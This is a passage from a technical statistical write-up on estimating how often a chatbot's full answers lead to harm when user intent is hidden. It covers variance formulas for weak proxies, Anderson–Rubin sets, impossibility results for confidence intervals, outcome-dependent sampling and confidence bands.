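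To calculate $\sigma^2$, assume that $Z$, $W$ and $Y$ are independent among users with the same intent and response type. Let $r_u$ be the share of users with intent $u$, $e_u$ the probability that the old policy fully answered them, and $m_u$ the probability that a full answer leads to harm. Write $s_u=m_u(1-m_u)$ for the variance of the harm label. Because the proxies are imperfect, users with the same intent get different bridge scores. Let $v_h(u)$ and $v_q(u)$ be the variances of $h(W)$ and $q(Z)$ among users with intent $u$. Then:

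1. $Y$ and $h(W)$ both average $m_u$ among full answers to these users, so the average of $\{Y-h(W)\}^2$ is $s_u+v_h(u)$.
2. $q(Z)$ averages $1/e_u$, so the average of its square is $1/e_u^2+v_q(u)$.
3. The remaining part, $h(W)-V$, has variance $\operatorname{Var}(m_U)+\sum_u r_uv_h(u)$.
4. The two parts of $\varphi$ are negatively related, because $h(W)$ enters them with opposite signs. The cross term is $-2\sum_u r_uv_h(u)$.

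Adding these up gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\sigma^2={}&\operatorname{Var}(m_U)+\sum_u r_u\frac{s_u}{e_u} &&\text{(present even if the log records intent)}\\
&+\sum_u r_u\frac{1-e_u}{e_u}\,v_h(u) &&\text{(errors in }W)\\
&+\sum_u r_ue_u\,s_u\,v_q(u) &&\text{(errors in }Z)\\
&+\sum_u r_ue_u\,v_h(u)\,v_q(u) &&\text{(errors in both)}
\end{aligned}$$

Define a proxy's strength $d$ as its detection rate minus its false-positive rate, which is 0.6 for the usual proxies in the running example. The average of $h(W)$ must differ between the two kinds of user by $m_1-m_0$, but $W$ equals 1 only $d_W$ more often in one group than in the other. The two scores must therefore differ by $(m_1-m_0)/d_W$. If $w_u$ is the share of users with intent $u$ who have $W=1$, then

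$$v_h(u)=\frac{(m_1-m_0)^2}{d_W^2}\,w_u(1-w_u)$$

The variance of $q(Z)$ has the same form, with $1/e_1-1/e_0$ in place of $m_1-m_0$ and $Z$ in place of $W$. The second line of $\sigma^2$ therefore grows as $1/d_W^2$, the third as $1/d_Z^2$ and the fourth as $1/(d_W^2d_Z^2)$. When both proxies are weak, the fourth line dominates. Halving the strength of one proxy then roughly quadruples the data needed, and halving both multiplies it by about 16.

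### Four pairs of proxies

The table applies the formula to a million conversations from the running example. Within each pair, $Z$ and $W$ are equally accurate.

| Detection / false positives | Variance from errors in both proxies | Total variance per record | Relative standard error | Expected first-stage F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% | 0.0021 | 0.0059 | 12.9% | 67 |
| 40% / 10% | 0.034 | 0.042 | 34% | 5.3 |
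| 20% / 10% | 2.74 | 2.78 | 278% | 1.05 |
| 30% / 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.0066 | 13.5% | 202 |

If the log recorded intent, the variance would be 0.0025 and the relative standard error 8.4%. The usual 70%/10% proxies more than double the variance, giving a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 7.5 harms per 10,000, which still excludes the unadjusted estimate of 2.1. With the 40%/10% pair, the interval would run from 2.0 to 10.0, which includes 2.1, so a million conversations would barely be enough to tell whether hidden intent had biased the unadjusted estimate.

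The last column comes from research on instrumental variables, since $Z$ serves as an instrument for $W$. The first-stage F statistic tests whether $W=1$ is more common among full answers with $Z=1$ than among those with $Z=0$. With a single $Z$, it is the difference between those two rates, divided by its standard error and then squared. *A Survey of Weak Instruments and Weak Identification* explains that the statistic's expected value is 1 plus a measure of the instruments' strength divided by their number, so the statistic would average 1 for a useless $Z$. With one instrument, *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) uses this expected value as a parameter describing the problem.

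The choice between the traditional and robust F matters when flags are rare. The traditional F assumes that $W$ is equally variable at every value of $Z$, and it would be about 13,000 for the 30%/0.1% pair. But the variance of $W$ is 0.107 among the 1,491 fully answered users with $Z=1$ and 0.0015 among the rest. The table uses the robust F, which allows for this difference. Lecture slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2018) advise against the traditional F and accept the robust one when there is only one instrument.

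### Where the variance formula fails

The correction for hidden intent divides by the difference that the $F$ statistic tests, and the variance formula assumes that sampling error in this denominator is small. The denominator's relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{F-1}$, where $F$ is the statistic's expected value. This error is 12%, 48%, 430% and 7% for the four pairs, in order.

For the 20%/10% pair, the estimated difference would have the wrong sign about 41% of the time, so the correction would often go in the wrong direction. At other times, the difference would be almost zero and the correction enormous. The 278% figure shows that the log contains hardly any usable information, but it can't be used to predict how widely real estimates would vary. The 34% for the 40%/10% pair is also doubtful.

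The NBER slides give 10 as a rule of thumb for the smallest acceptable F, but Keane and Neal warn in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* that two-stage least squares still performs poorly when F is 10. According to *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020), the usual confidence interval is safe without further assumptions only if the expected F is above 142.6, and only the 30%/0.1% pair reaches that. The strength part of F grows in proportion to the log's size, so the 20%/10% pair would need about 160 million conversations to reach even 10.

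A high F doesn't guarantee a small error, because F doesn't depend on the harm labels. The 30%/0.1% pair has three times the F of the 70%/10% pair but a slightly larger error. Only about 30 of the 189 logged harms in the 30%/0.1% pair have $Z=1$, but the treatment bridge gives each of them a weight of 14, so they account for 424 of the estimated 599 harms per million. A few more or fewer of these harms would noticeably change the estimate.

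The variance formula also treats the bridges as known, so it leaves out some of the error from estimating them. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* measures proxy strength by $\kappa$, the smallest singular value of the matrix of average products between functions of $Z$ and functions of $W$, counting only records with the relevant response type. The paper uses the fact that both bridges come from this matrix to prove a bound on the bias of order $1/(n\kappa)$, apart from factors for the number of functions and how well they can represent the bridges. Multiplying separate bounds on the two bridges' errors would give a weaker bound of order $1/(n\kappa^2)$. The paper also proves that the dependence on $\kappa$ can't generally be improved for these estimators. For the bias to be negligible next to the usual sampling error, $\kappa$ must be much larger than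 $1/\sqrt n$.

With a million conversations, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.001. If the analyst codes each proxy as +1 or −1, $\kappa$ is 0.0018 for the 70%/10% pair and 0.00005 for the 20%/10% pair, so the theorem guarantees little for either. $\kappa$ also depends on the coding. The 30%/0.1% pair is the strongest as measured by F, but its $\kappa$ is only 0.0004, mainly because so few users have either flag.

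The paper's simulations used 3,200 records to estimate the probability that an outcome falls below each of many thresholds. With the weakest proxies and no penalty, the median bias at the worst threshold was about 4.4, even though a probability can't exceed 1. A ridge penalty reduced the bias to 0.19, which is still far too large for estimating a harm rate of 0.0006.

### Pooling many weak proxies

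Wang, Chan and Ye (2025), in *GMM with Many Weak Moment Conditions and Nuisance Parameters*, consider whether many weak proxies together can substitute for a strong one. They point out that when the proxies are weak, standard proximal estimates may not approach the truth even in large samples.

The usual procedure looks for the parameter value that comes closest to satisfying all the equations. The expected size of the violations has two parts:

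$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{2N}\,\bar g(\beta)^{\top}M\,\bar g(\beta)}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{2N}\operatorname{tr}\{M\,\Omega(\beta)\}}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a trial value of the parameter, $\bar g(\beta)$ the true violation of each equation at that value, $\Omega(\beta)$ the average products of individual records' violations, $M$ the weights on the equations and $N$ the number of records. The signal is smallest at the correct value, but the noise may be smallest at another value. The noise hardly matters when the proxies are strong, because the signal then rises steeply on either side of the correct value. With many weak proxies, the signal is nearly flat, so the noise can move the minimum away from the correct value.

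Recalculating the weights at every trial value of $\beta$, with $M=\Omega(\beta)^{-1}$, solves this problem. The noise term then no longer depends on $\beta$, so it can't move the minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is approximately normal in large samples, even when flexible models supply other parts of the calculation. However, the cube of the number of equations must be small compared with the number of records, so a million records allow far fewer than 100 equations. Their variance formula also includes a term that the usual formula omits, which tends to make the usual estimate of the variance too small.

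This method can't help an analyst who has only one binary $Z$ and one binary $W$, because there is nothing to pool. A developer would need dozens of valid signs of intent.

### When answers rarely lead to harm, and when intent is rare

A harm can be rare because even users with harmful intent rarely succeed, or because few users have harmful intent. The data needed grows in inverse proportion to the harm rate in the first case, but can grow with the inverse square of that rate in the second.

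Suppose first that the mix of users stays the same but full answers become less dangerous, so that every $m_u$ falls by the same factor. The harm rate $V$ falls by that factor too. Since $s_u$ is almost equal to $m_u$ when harm is rare, the terms that contain $s_u$ fall in proportion to $V$. The others contain squared differences between harm probabilities, so they fall as $V^2$ and soon stop mattering. What remains is

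$$\sigma^2\approx V\sum_u r_u\frac{m_u}{V}\Big\{\frac1{e_u}+e_uv_q(u)\Big\}=KV$$

where $K$ doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. The squared relative error is $\sigma^2/(nV^2)$, or about $K/(nV)$. The number of conversations needed for a given relative error therefore grows as $1/V$, just as it does when a developer simply counts harms. Weak proxies make $K$ larger, but they don't change this pattern.

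Now suppose that full answers stay as dangerous as before in the hands of users with harmful intent, but the share of such users, $r$, shrinks. If ordinary users cause negligible harm, $V$ is about $rm_1$. The variance from users with harmful intent shrinks with $r$, but the variance from ordinary users ($u=0$) approaches a constant:

$$\sigma^2\to v_h(0)\Big\{\frac{1-e_0}{e_0}+e_0v_q(0)\Big\}=C$$

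The squared relative error is then about $C/(nr^2m_1^2)$, so the data needed grow as $1/V^2$.

The constant comes from false alarms. Ordinary users' positive and negative bridge scores average out to almost zero, but they don't cancel exactly in a finite log. The leftover noise depends on the number of ordinary users, which barely changes as harmful intent gets rarer, while the number of harms to be estimated keeps falling.

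The next table shows how many conversations the developer would need for a relative standard error of 10%. The harm rate falls tenfold from each row to the next. In the columns for fewer harmful users, the harm probability for ordinary users also falls tenfold, so that the totals match.

| Harm rate | Less dangerous answers, 70%/10% proxies | Fewer harmful users, 70%/10% proxies | Fewer harmful users, 30%/0.1% proxies |
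|---|---|---|---|
| 6 per 10,000 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.8 million |
| 6 per 100,000 | 11 million | 71 million | 18 million |
| 6 per million | 107 million | 6.2 billion | 200 million |

In the middle column, the last tenfold drop in the harm rate multiplies the data needed by 87. The 30%/0.1% pair will follow the same pattern, but only at much lower harm rates. For the 70%/10% pair, false alarms among ordinary users become the largest source of variance when fewer than about 0.6% of users have harmful intent. For the 30%/0.1% pair, this happens when fewer than about 1 in 90,000 do. In the running example, 1% of users have harmful intent, which is already close to the 0.6% threshold.

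The developer therefore needs to know why a harm is rare. Detailed advice on a difficult crime might attract many would-be criminals, few of whom succeed. Advice on an easy crime that few people want to commit could have the same harm rate, but estimating that rate would take far more data. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the harm rate alone or from the number of harms in the log.

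### False positives and missed users

When harmful intent is rare, a low false-positive rate is usually worth more than a high detection rate. If $f_W$ and $f_Z$ are small false-positive rates, the product term for ordinary users is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{f_Wf_Z}{d_W^2\,d_Z^2}$$

In the first table, the 40%/10% and 30%/0.1% proxies have almost the same strength, 0.30 and 0.299. The second proxy misses more users with harmful intent but has less than a sixth of the variance. It is also nearly as precise as the 70%/10% proxy, which detects more than twice as many of these users.

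However, raising the detection rate can sometimes reduce variance more than lowering the false-positive rate. When both proxies are equally accurate, strength enters the product term to the fourth power, while the false-positive rate directly enters it only as a square. If both proxies start with a 40% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate, halving the false-positive rate to 5% lowers the total variance from 0.042 to 0.011, while doubling the detection rate to 80% instead lowers it to 0.0044.

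There is much more room to reduce false positives than to raise detection. A detection rate of 40% can rise by a factor of 2.5 at most, whereas a stricter threshold may cut false positives a hundredfold. Reducing false positives also lowers the variance more per percentage point. Raising detection from 40% to 45% leaves a variance of 0.025, more than twice what remains after cutting false positives from 10% to 5%.

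An analyst who turns a continuous risk score into a yes-or-no proxy should therefore probably set a high threshold, but not an extreme one. A proxy with a 30% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate gives an error of 13.5%, and eliminating its false positives would hardly change that. Raising its detection rate to 70% would cut the error to 9.4%, close to the 8.4% for recorded intent, while lowering it to 15% would raise the error to about 20%.

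The odds-ratio check described earlier would work against this advice, because its limit of 2 rules out the 30%/0.1% pair.

### Keeping all the harms and few other conversations

Collecting proxies may take a lot of work, for example if someone has to review each user's earlier conversations. A developer might then collect them for every harmful conversation but only a sample of the others. Epidemiologists often do this when studying rare diseases, and call it outcome-dependent sampling.

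If the developer draws the sample at random and knows the sampling rate, no new theory is needed. Suppose the team keeps all 189 harms and a random tenth of the other conversations. It can count each harmless conversation ten times and use the same formulas. The variance per original conversation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2Y]+10\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2(1-Y)]$$

The relative standard error rises from 12.9% to 28% for the 70%/10% pair and from 13.5% to 20% for the 30%/0.1% pair. Harmless conversations add almost nothing to precision when the developer only counts harms, but here the developer also uses them to estimate how $Z$ and $W$ are related and which users are missing from the full answers. The stricter pair loses less precision because ordinary users contribute less of its variance. With a 1% sample, the expected F would fall to about 1.7 for the first pair and 3 for the second, too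 low for the variance formula to be reliable.

Sampling that depends on intent in an unknown way is harder to correct for. A file of incidents that users report or investigators find will miss some harms, and its harmless conversations may be there because their users looked suspicious. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adapts the proximal method to a similar problem. Test-negative studies include only people who got tested for an infection. People who take more care of their health are more likely to get vaccinated and to get tested when ill, so hidden behaviour affects both the treatment and the sample.

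The method has two steps. The analyst first estimates the treatment bridge from people who tested negative, by solving

$$\mathbb{E}[q(Z,a,X)\mid W,A=a,X,Y=0,S=1]=\frac{1}{P(A=a\mid W,X,Y=0,S=1)}$$

where $S=1$ means that the person is in the sample. The analyst then applies the bridge to people who tested positive and compares the treated with the untreated:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RR}}=\frac{\sum_i q(Z_i,1,X_i)\,A_iY_i}{\sum_i q(Z_i,0,X_i)\,(1-A_i)Y_i}$$

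This estimates the risk ratio, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]/\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$. It works because sampling changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, but it requires strong conditions. Any effect of the treatment on who enters the sample must go through the outcome. The risk ratio must also be the same for every value of the hidden variable; otherwise, sampling more of one kind of person would change the average ratio.

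The outcome must also be rare, so that people without the infection resemble the whole population. Li and colleagues require its probability to be at most some small $\delta$ in every group with the same treatment, hidden variable and proxy value. The two sides of the bridge equation then agree to within a factor of $(1-\delta)^3$ in either direction. A low average rate of AI harm doesn't guarantee that every group meets this condition. In the running example, only 6 in 10,000 full answers lead to harm across all users, but 5% do among users with harmful intent. The bridge equation could therefore be off by about 14% downwards or 17% upwards.

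A companion paper, *Doubly Robust Proximal Causal Inference under Confounded Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2022), uses the odds ratio, which compares odds of harm, $P/(1-P)$, instead of probabilities. This changes two of the conditions. The treatment may affect who enters the sample, provided it doesn't change how much more likely people with the outcome are to enter than people without it. The odds ratio, rather than the risk ratio, must be the same for everyone. Estimating an odds ratio doesn't require a rare outcome, but interpreting it as a risk ratio generally does. The two ratios differ by a factor of between $1-\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$, or by about 5% at most if $\delta$ is 0.05.

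The companion paper also adds an outcome bridge, whose average equals the odds of the outcome instead of its probability. The combined estimate is correct if either bridge is. In simulations with 100,000 records, relying on a single wrong bridge gave a bias of −0.11 or −0.12 in the log odds ratio. The combined estimator's bias was −0.02 or −0.03 when one bridge was wrong and −0.09 when both were.

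Li and colleagues applied the original method to COVID-19 vaccination in the University of Michigan's health system between April and December 2021. The response-side proxy was whether a person had immunisation visits before December 2020, when no COVID-19 vaccine was yet available. The harm-side proxy was whether the person later had at least one of several unrelated problems, such as an injury, an eye or ear disorder, or a skin infection. Past immunisation predicted both infection and the unrelated problems even after adjustment for recorded traits, which is a sign of hidden bias.

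The method estimated that vaccination reduced the risk of infection by 94.0%, with a 95% interval of 92.1% to 95.4%. An ordinary logistic regression gave 95.8%. The correction therefore raised vaccinated people's estimated risk from 4.2% to 6.0% of unvaccinated people's risk. The corrected figure is closer to the 94% and 95% from randomised trials of two of the vaccines. This is modest support for the method, since the trials involved different people at a different time.

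A vaccine study can report a risk ratio, but a chatbot developer needs the harm rate itself. In the running example, the ratio is undefined because refusals cause no harm, which makes the denominator zero. Suppose instead that $Y$ counted every burglary, including those by users the model refused. After a refusal, 1% of users with harmful intent and 0.002% of the others commit a burglary, and a full answer raises these figures to 5% and 0.01%. The risk ratio is 5 for both groups, as the method requires.

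To turn this ratio of 5 into a harm rate, the developer must multiply it by the burglary rate that would result if the model refused everyone. That rate is 1.2 per 10,000, which gives the correct harm rate of 6.0 per 10,000. The burglary rate among users whom the old model refused is higher, at 7.7 per 10,000, because the old policy refused dangerous users more often. Using that rate instead would give 38 per 10,000. The correct baseline is itself a causal quantity, confounded by the same hidden intent, and the developer can't estimate it from a sample with unknown selection.

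## How far a confidence interval can be trusted

With the 70%/10% proxies and a million conversations, the variance formula gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 7.5 harms per 10,000. This is a Wald interval, which is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. The theorems behind it apply to one fixed distribution as the log grows. But a developer has a log of fixed size and doesn't know which distribution produced it, so the interval should work for every distribution consistent with the log.

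Let $C_n$ be an interval computed from $n$ conversations, and $V(P)$ the harm rate under distribution $P$. The two guarantees are

$$\text{pointwise: }\inf_P\liminf_{n\to\infty}P\{V(P)\in C_n\}\ge0.95\qquad\text{uniform: }\liminf_{n\to\infty}\inf_PP\{V(P)\in C_n\}\ge0.95$$

Under the pointwise guarantee, the log size needed for a reliable interval can differ between distributions. For example, proxies with 11% detection and 10% false positives still satisfy this guarantee eventually, even though they would need about 1.6 trillion conversations to reach an expected $F$ of 10. The uniform guarantee requires one log size that is enough for every distribution in the model.

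### Dividing by a number that may be zero

The correction for hidden intent contains the ratio $\delta_Y/\delta_W$, where $\delta_Y$ is the difference in harm rate between full answers with $Z=1$ and those with $Z=0$, and $\delta_W$ is the difference between the same two groups in the share with $W=1$.

*On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (Graham and Rotnitzky, 2026) describes weak instruments as a ratio problem. A Wald interval always has a finite length, but if $\delta_W$ can't be distinguished from zero using the log, the data are compatible with arbitrarily large ratios.

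Anderson and Rubin published a test in 1949 that avoids the division. For each candidate ratio $b$, the analyst computes

$$T(b)=\frac{\hat\delta_Y-b\,\hat\delta_W}{\text{standard error of }(\hat\delta_Y-b\,\hat\delta_W)}$$

and keeps $b$ if $T(b)$ lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If $b$ is the true ratio, the numerator is zero on average however weak the proxies are. Lee (2026), in *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test*, explains that with normally distributed errors of constant variance, the test's reference distribution is exact and doesn't depend on the instruments' strength. With yes-or-no variables, the test relies on a large-sample approximation.

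The table applies both methods to the expected counts for a million conversations.

| Proxies | True ratio | Wald interval | Anderson–Rubin set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% | 0.083 | 0.054 to 0.112 | 0.058 to 0.118 |
| 40% / 10% | 0.166 | −0.004 to 0.34 | 0.071 to 2.8 |
| 20% / 10% | 0.499 | −3.7 to 4.7 | everything except −0.020 to 0.006 |

The last set is unbounded because, for very large $b$, the test only checks whether $\delta_W$ differs from zero. If the log has too little evidence that it does, the test can't exclude any large ratio.

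Lee finds a similar pattern in real data. In a study of retirement saving, where the instrument is strong, the Wald and Anderson–Rubin sets are nearly identical. The Anderson–Rubin sets are substantially wider in a study of schooling and earnings that uses quarter of birth, a much weaker instrument.

Lee also allows the instrument to affect the outcome directly, up to a limit $g$ that the analyst chooses. The test keeps a candidate ratio if some direct effect within the limit would make it consistent with the data. For a single binary $Z$, the ratio is then uncertain by $\pm g/|\delta_W|$ even with an infinite log. Suppose $Z$ is an account flag that might directly change the harm rate by up to 1 per 10,000, perhaps because it triggers investigations. The ratio is then uncertain by ±0.011 for the 70%/10% proxies and by ±0.40 for the 20%/10% proxies.

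### The impossibility result

The harm rate depends on more than this ratio, and no general version of the Anderson–Rubin method exists for it. Smucler, Robins and Rotnitzky (2025), in *On the asymptotic validity of confidence sets for linear functionals of solutions*, prove a limit on what any method can achieve. Their premises are mostly ones that earlier sections have used:

- The records are independent draws from one distribution.
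- $Z$ and $W$ each have a continuous component, or both have the same finite number of values. Two binary proxies qualify.
- The target is an average of the outcome bridge that changes only slightly when the bridge changes slightly.
- An outcome bridge and a treatment bridge with finite variance both exist. If the outcome bridge isn't unique, every solution gives the same target.
- The analyst may know the target's possible range, and may assume overlap or similar regularity conditions.
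- $Z$ and W may be arbitrarily weakly related, though not completely unrelated.

The proof starts from a distribution in which the proxies are unrelated to each other and to harm. For any value the target could take, the statistical model contains distributions that have this value and are arbitrarily close to the starting distribution.

This can happen in a version of the running example where $Z$ is nearly useless, so that $\delta_W$ is 0.0001 percentage points, and the other quantities in the correction stay the same. The formula then gives a harm rate of 6.0 per 10,000 if $\delta_Y$ is 0.0008 per 10,000, and 50 per 10,000 if $\delta_Y$ is 0.0103 per 10,000. With a million conversations, the sampling error in $\delta_Y$ is about 0.5 per 10,000, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the log.

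It follows that any uniformly valid 95% interval is, under some distribution in the model, at least as wide as the target's whole range with a probability of at least about 90% in large samples. Wald intervals shrink towards zero width under every distribution, so they can't be uniformly valid. It also follows that no estimator is uniformly consistent. However large the log, every estimator has an average error above some fixed amount under at least one distribution.

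Both results hold even when every variable is binary, so they don't come from the difficulty of estimating complicated functions. They also hold if the analyst assumes strong identification, the condition under which ordinary inference is possible for a single distribution.

A harm rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so an interval that is reliable no matter how weak the proxies are must sometimes cover that whole range. It can still be short when the proxies are strong. Outside evidence that the rate can't exceed 1% would reduce the worst-case width to 100 per 10,000, which is still about 17 times the true rate in the running example.

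An analyst could avoid the result by ruling out proxies below a certain strength. But the log alone isn't always enough to do this, and for the 20%/10% pair it isn't even enough to show that $\delta_W$ is positive.

### An interval for binary proxies

For binary proxies and a candidate that fully answers everyone, Smucler and colleagues write the harm rate as

$$V=\frac{\delta_Y}{\delta_W}\big\{P(W{=}1)-P(W{=}1\mid Z{=}1,A{=}1)\big\}+P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}1,A{=}1)$$

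The analyst makes separate intervals for $\delta_W$, for $\delta_Y$ times the expression in braces, and for the last term. Each interval has 98.3% coverage, so all three contain their true values at least 95% of the time. The final set contains every harm rate between 0 and 1 that some combination of values from the three intervals would produce. Ordinary Wald intervals are safe for these three quantities, since none requires dividing by $\delta_W$.

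Smucler and colleagues list several drawbacks. The set is wider than necessary, it isn't clear how to divide the 5% error among the intervals, and the analyst can group the terms in many ways. The grouping can change the set a lot. In the running example with the 70%/10% proxies, the formula above gives 0 to 10.7 per 10,000, while an equivalent formula that starts from the users with $Z=0$ gives 3.4 to 10.4.

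An analyst can do better by using the Anderson–Rubin set for the ratio. The earlier correction formula multiplies this ratio by the shortfall of users with $W=1$ among full answers, then adds the logged harm rate. Combining a 98.3% Anderson–Rubin set for the ratio with 98.3% intervals for the shortfall and the logged harm rate gives the following results for a million conversations, again from expected counts.

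| Proxies | Wald interval per 10,000 | Combined set per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 10% | 4.5 to 7.5 | 4.1 to 8.8 |
| 30% / 0.1% | 4.4 to 7.6 | 3.8 to 8.5 |
| 40% / 10% | 2.0 to 10.0 | 3.0 to 10,000 |
| 20% / 10% | −27 to 39 | 0 to 10,000 |

With the two better pairs, protecting against weak proxies widens the interval only modestly. With the 40%/10% pair, the log gives no upper limit, because the 98.3% interval for $\delta_W$ includes zero. But the lower limit of 3.0 excludes the unadjusted estimate of 2.1, which the Wald interval couldn't. A symmetric interval doesn't reflect the uncertainty, because a smaller $\delta_W$ could raise the harm rate enormously, while a larger one could lower it only moderately.

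This approach becomes unwieldy when the proxies have many values or the log has many contexts. Smucler and colleagues prove that a more direct extension, testing each candidate harm rate with the doubly robust formula, doesn't work. In the ordinary Anderson–Rubin test, the weak denominator appears in both the estimate and its standard error, so it cancels. But the doubly robust formula uses estimates of both bridges, and nothing cancels. Smucler and colleagues looked for a different form of the test that would work with binary variables but found none, and they describe the general case as an open problem.

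### Distributions close to the true one

Uniform validity over a whole model may be more than a developer needs, since a large log can rule out many distributions. Graham and Rotnitzky study local validity, which requires an interval to work only for distributions close to the true one. They measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, whose square is

$$H^2(P,P')=\frac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{p'}\big)^2$$

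where $p$ and $p'$ are the densities. If this distance is small compared with $1/\sqrt n$, no test can reliably distinguish the two distributions from $n$ records.

Two binary proxies meet this standard as long as $Z$ and $W$ are associated among full answers. Small enough changes in the distribution then change the harm rate only slightly, so ordinary inference works if the log is large enough. Weaker proxies require a larger log. With a million conversations and the 20%/10% pair, the data can't rule out distributions where $\delta_W$ is zero.

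For continuous risk scores, Graham and Rotnitzky prove that, under mild conditions, arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can change the target by an arbitrarily large amount. Unless the analyst limits the target's range, every locally valid interval must then have infinite expected length, whatever the sample size. This again happens because such scores have extremely weak components. The same problem occurs with discrete proxies if both bridge equations have more than one solution.

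One remedy is to assume that the average square of the smallest outcome bridge stays below the same constant for every distribution in the model. The same kind of bound on the treatment bridge also works. Under either bound, the target changes continuously with the distribution, provided the other parts of the two equations do too. The weakest components may still be hard to estimate, but their coefficients can no longer be enormous.

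Wald intervals require the target to change at a predictable rate as the distribution changes, not just continuously. The table gives the results when both equations are ill-posed and omits some technical conditions.

| Uniform bound on | Which equation has a unique solution | Is ordinary inference locally valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bridge | Outcome bridge equation | Yes |
| Outcome bridge | Only the treatment bridge equation (continuous proxies) | No |
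| Both bridges | Neither | No |
| The source condition for the outcome bridge | Neither | Yes |

The source condition is that the bridge depends little on weak components. The last row requires this condition to hold with the same constant throughout the statistical model. The results are the same if the two bridges are swapped.

Collecting more data doesn't help where ordinary inference fails. In a simulation with discrete variables, Graham and Rotnitzky moved the true distribution closer to a problematic one as the sample grew. A nominal 95% Wald interval covered the true value 65% of the time with 200 records, but only 55% of the time with 200,000. The bias shrank only as fast as the standard error, so it stayed just as large relative to the width of the interval.

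### Which conditions a harm analyst could defend

The uniform bound has a natural justification in some related problems. In an ordinary instrumental variable problem, the unknown function is often the average outcome at each treatment level, which can't exceed the largest possible outcome. An outcome bridge has no such meaning, and Graham and Rotnitzky know of no practical interpretation that would justify a bound on it. Its scores needn't be probabilities, as the running example showed.

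Their unlimited jumps conflict with the proximal assumptions, because the average effect on a bounded outcome must be bounded too. Those assumptions may exclude the worst distributions in some way nobody has worked out yet. But Graham and Rotnitzky think it plausible that even slight violations of the assumptions would bring the problem back.

With binary proxies and two kinds of intent, an analyst could use outside evidence to defend a bound. Suppose a sample of thoroughly investigated accounts shows that $W$ has a strength of at least 0.3, and other evidence shows that no group's harm probability exceeds 5%. Then the outcome bridge's two scores can differ by at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. To bound the treatment bridge, the analyst would need a minimum strength for $Z$ and a minimum rate of full answers for each kind of user.

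Uniqueness is also easy to defend when both proxies are binary, because any association between them among full answers is enough. With continuous scores, uniqueness can't be usefully tested. Graham and Rotnitzky cite a proof that, for a broad class of distributions, no valid test can detect it better than chance.

The uniform source condition seems the hardest to justify. Graham and Rotnitzky know of no structural reason for it in any of their examples, and the running example is close to the opposite case.

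A harm analyst should therefore probably prefer proxies with few values, at least when the main concern is a trustworthy interval. But with fewer values, a bridge is less likely to exist, as in the locksmith example. Without a bridge, the estimate would be wrong, and even a well-computed interval would be centered on the wrong harm rate.

### Confidence bands with weak proxies

*Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* allows the proxies to get weaker as the log grows, provided their strength, measured by $\kappa$, stays much larger than $1/\sqrt n$.

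In the paper's simulations, its sharper bound on the bias was much smaller than the older bound, which multiplies separate bounds for the two bridges. When a ridge penalty reduced the median bias to 0.19, the sharper bound was 0.37 and the older one was 10.1. The older bound was useless in this case because an estimated probability can't be off by more than 1.

The paper also constructs confidence bands for the whole distribution of outcomes under each treatment:

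1. Estimate the probability that the outcome falls below each threshold, using the doubly robust formula with sample splitting.
2. Estimate each record's contribution to the error at every threshold.
3. Randomly flip the signs of these contributions many times, and record the largest total error across all thresholds and both treatments.
4. Use the 95th percentile of these largest errors as the band's half-width.

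Reading the bands sideways gives limits for each quantile, such as the median, and therefore for the treatment's effect on it.

The researchers tested the new bands for quantile effects with four outcome distributions and samples of 1,600, 3,200 and 4,800 records, running each combination 500 times. The new bands covered the true effects at all quantiles from 10% to 90% in 99.8% to 100% of runs. A standard method with a nominal level of 95% did so in only 68.4% to 89.2% of runs. The new bands were on average about 20% wider than ideal 95% bands, which require information the analyst wouldn't have.

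In this comparison, the standard method's low coverage mostly reflects its need to estimate the density of the outcomes near each quantile. The new method doesn't need that estimate, and the researchers chose outcome distributions that make the density hard to estimate. Both methods used the same proximal estimates, so the comparison doesn't show that the new method solves the problem of weak proxies.

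The tests also did not involve rare events. If 6 in 10,000 conversations lead to harm, every quantile up to 99.94% is zero, so a candidate could cause harm many times as often without changing any quantile between 10% and 90%. A developer could instead use the band for the distribution itself, which contains an interval for the probability of no harm. But the paper leaves the case where $\kappa$ and $1/\sqrt n$ are of similar size to future work, and with a million conversations, $\kappa$ is less than twice $1/\sqrt n$ even for the 70%/10% pair.

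### Many weak proxies

Wang and colleagues' method for pooling many weak proxies gives ordinary normal intervals. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because they assume that the total information about the target grows without limit, and at least in proportion to the number of equations. Dozens of nearly useless proxies wouldn't satisfy this assumption.

When the equations are weak, the estimate approaches the truth more slowly than the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Errors in any models the analyst fits first, for example to adjust for context, also matter more. Small errors in these models have little effect on the estimate when there are a few strong equations, but they accumulate when there are many weak ones. The equations must then be insensitive to small modelling errors at every trial value, not only at the true one.

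Having more equations than unknowns also makes it possible to check the equations. If they are all correct, one set of values should nearly satisfy them all. Wang and colleagues multiply the minimum of their objective by twice the number of records and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of equations minus the number of unknowns. A large result means that at least one equation is wrong, perhaps because a proxy is invalid or the model has the wrong shape. The running example has two equations and two unknowns, so this test can't be used on it. Even with many proxies, the test could miss a flaw that affects all of them in the same way.

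### What to check and report

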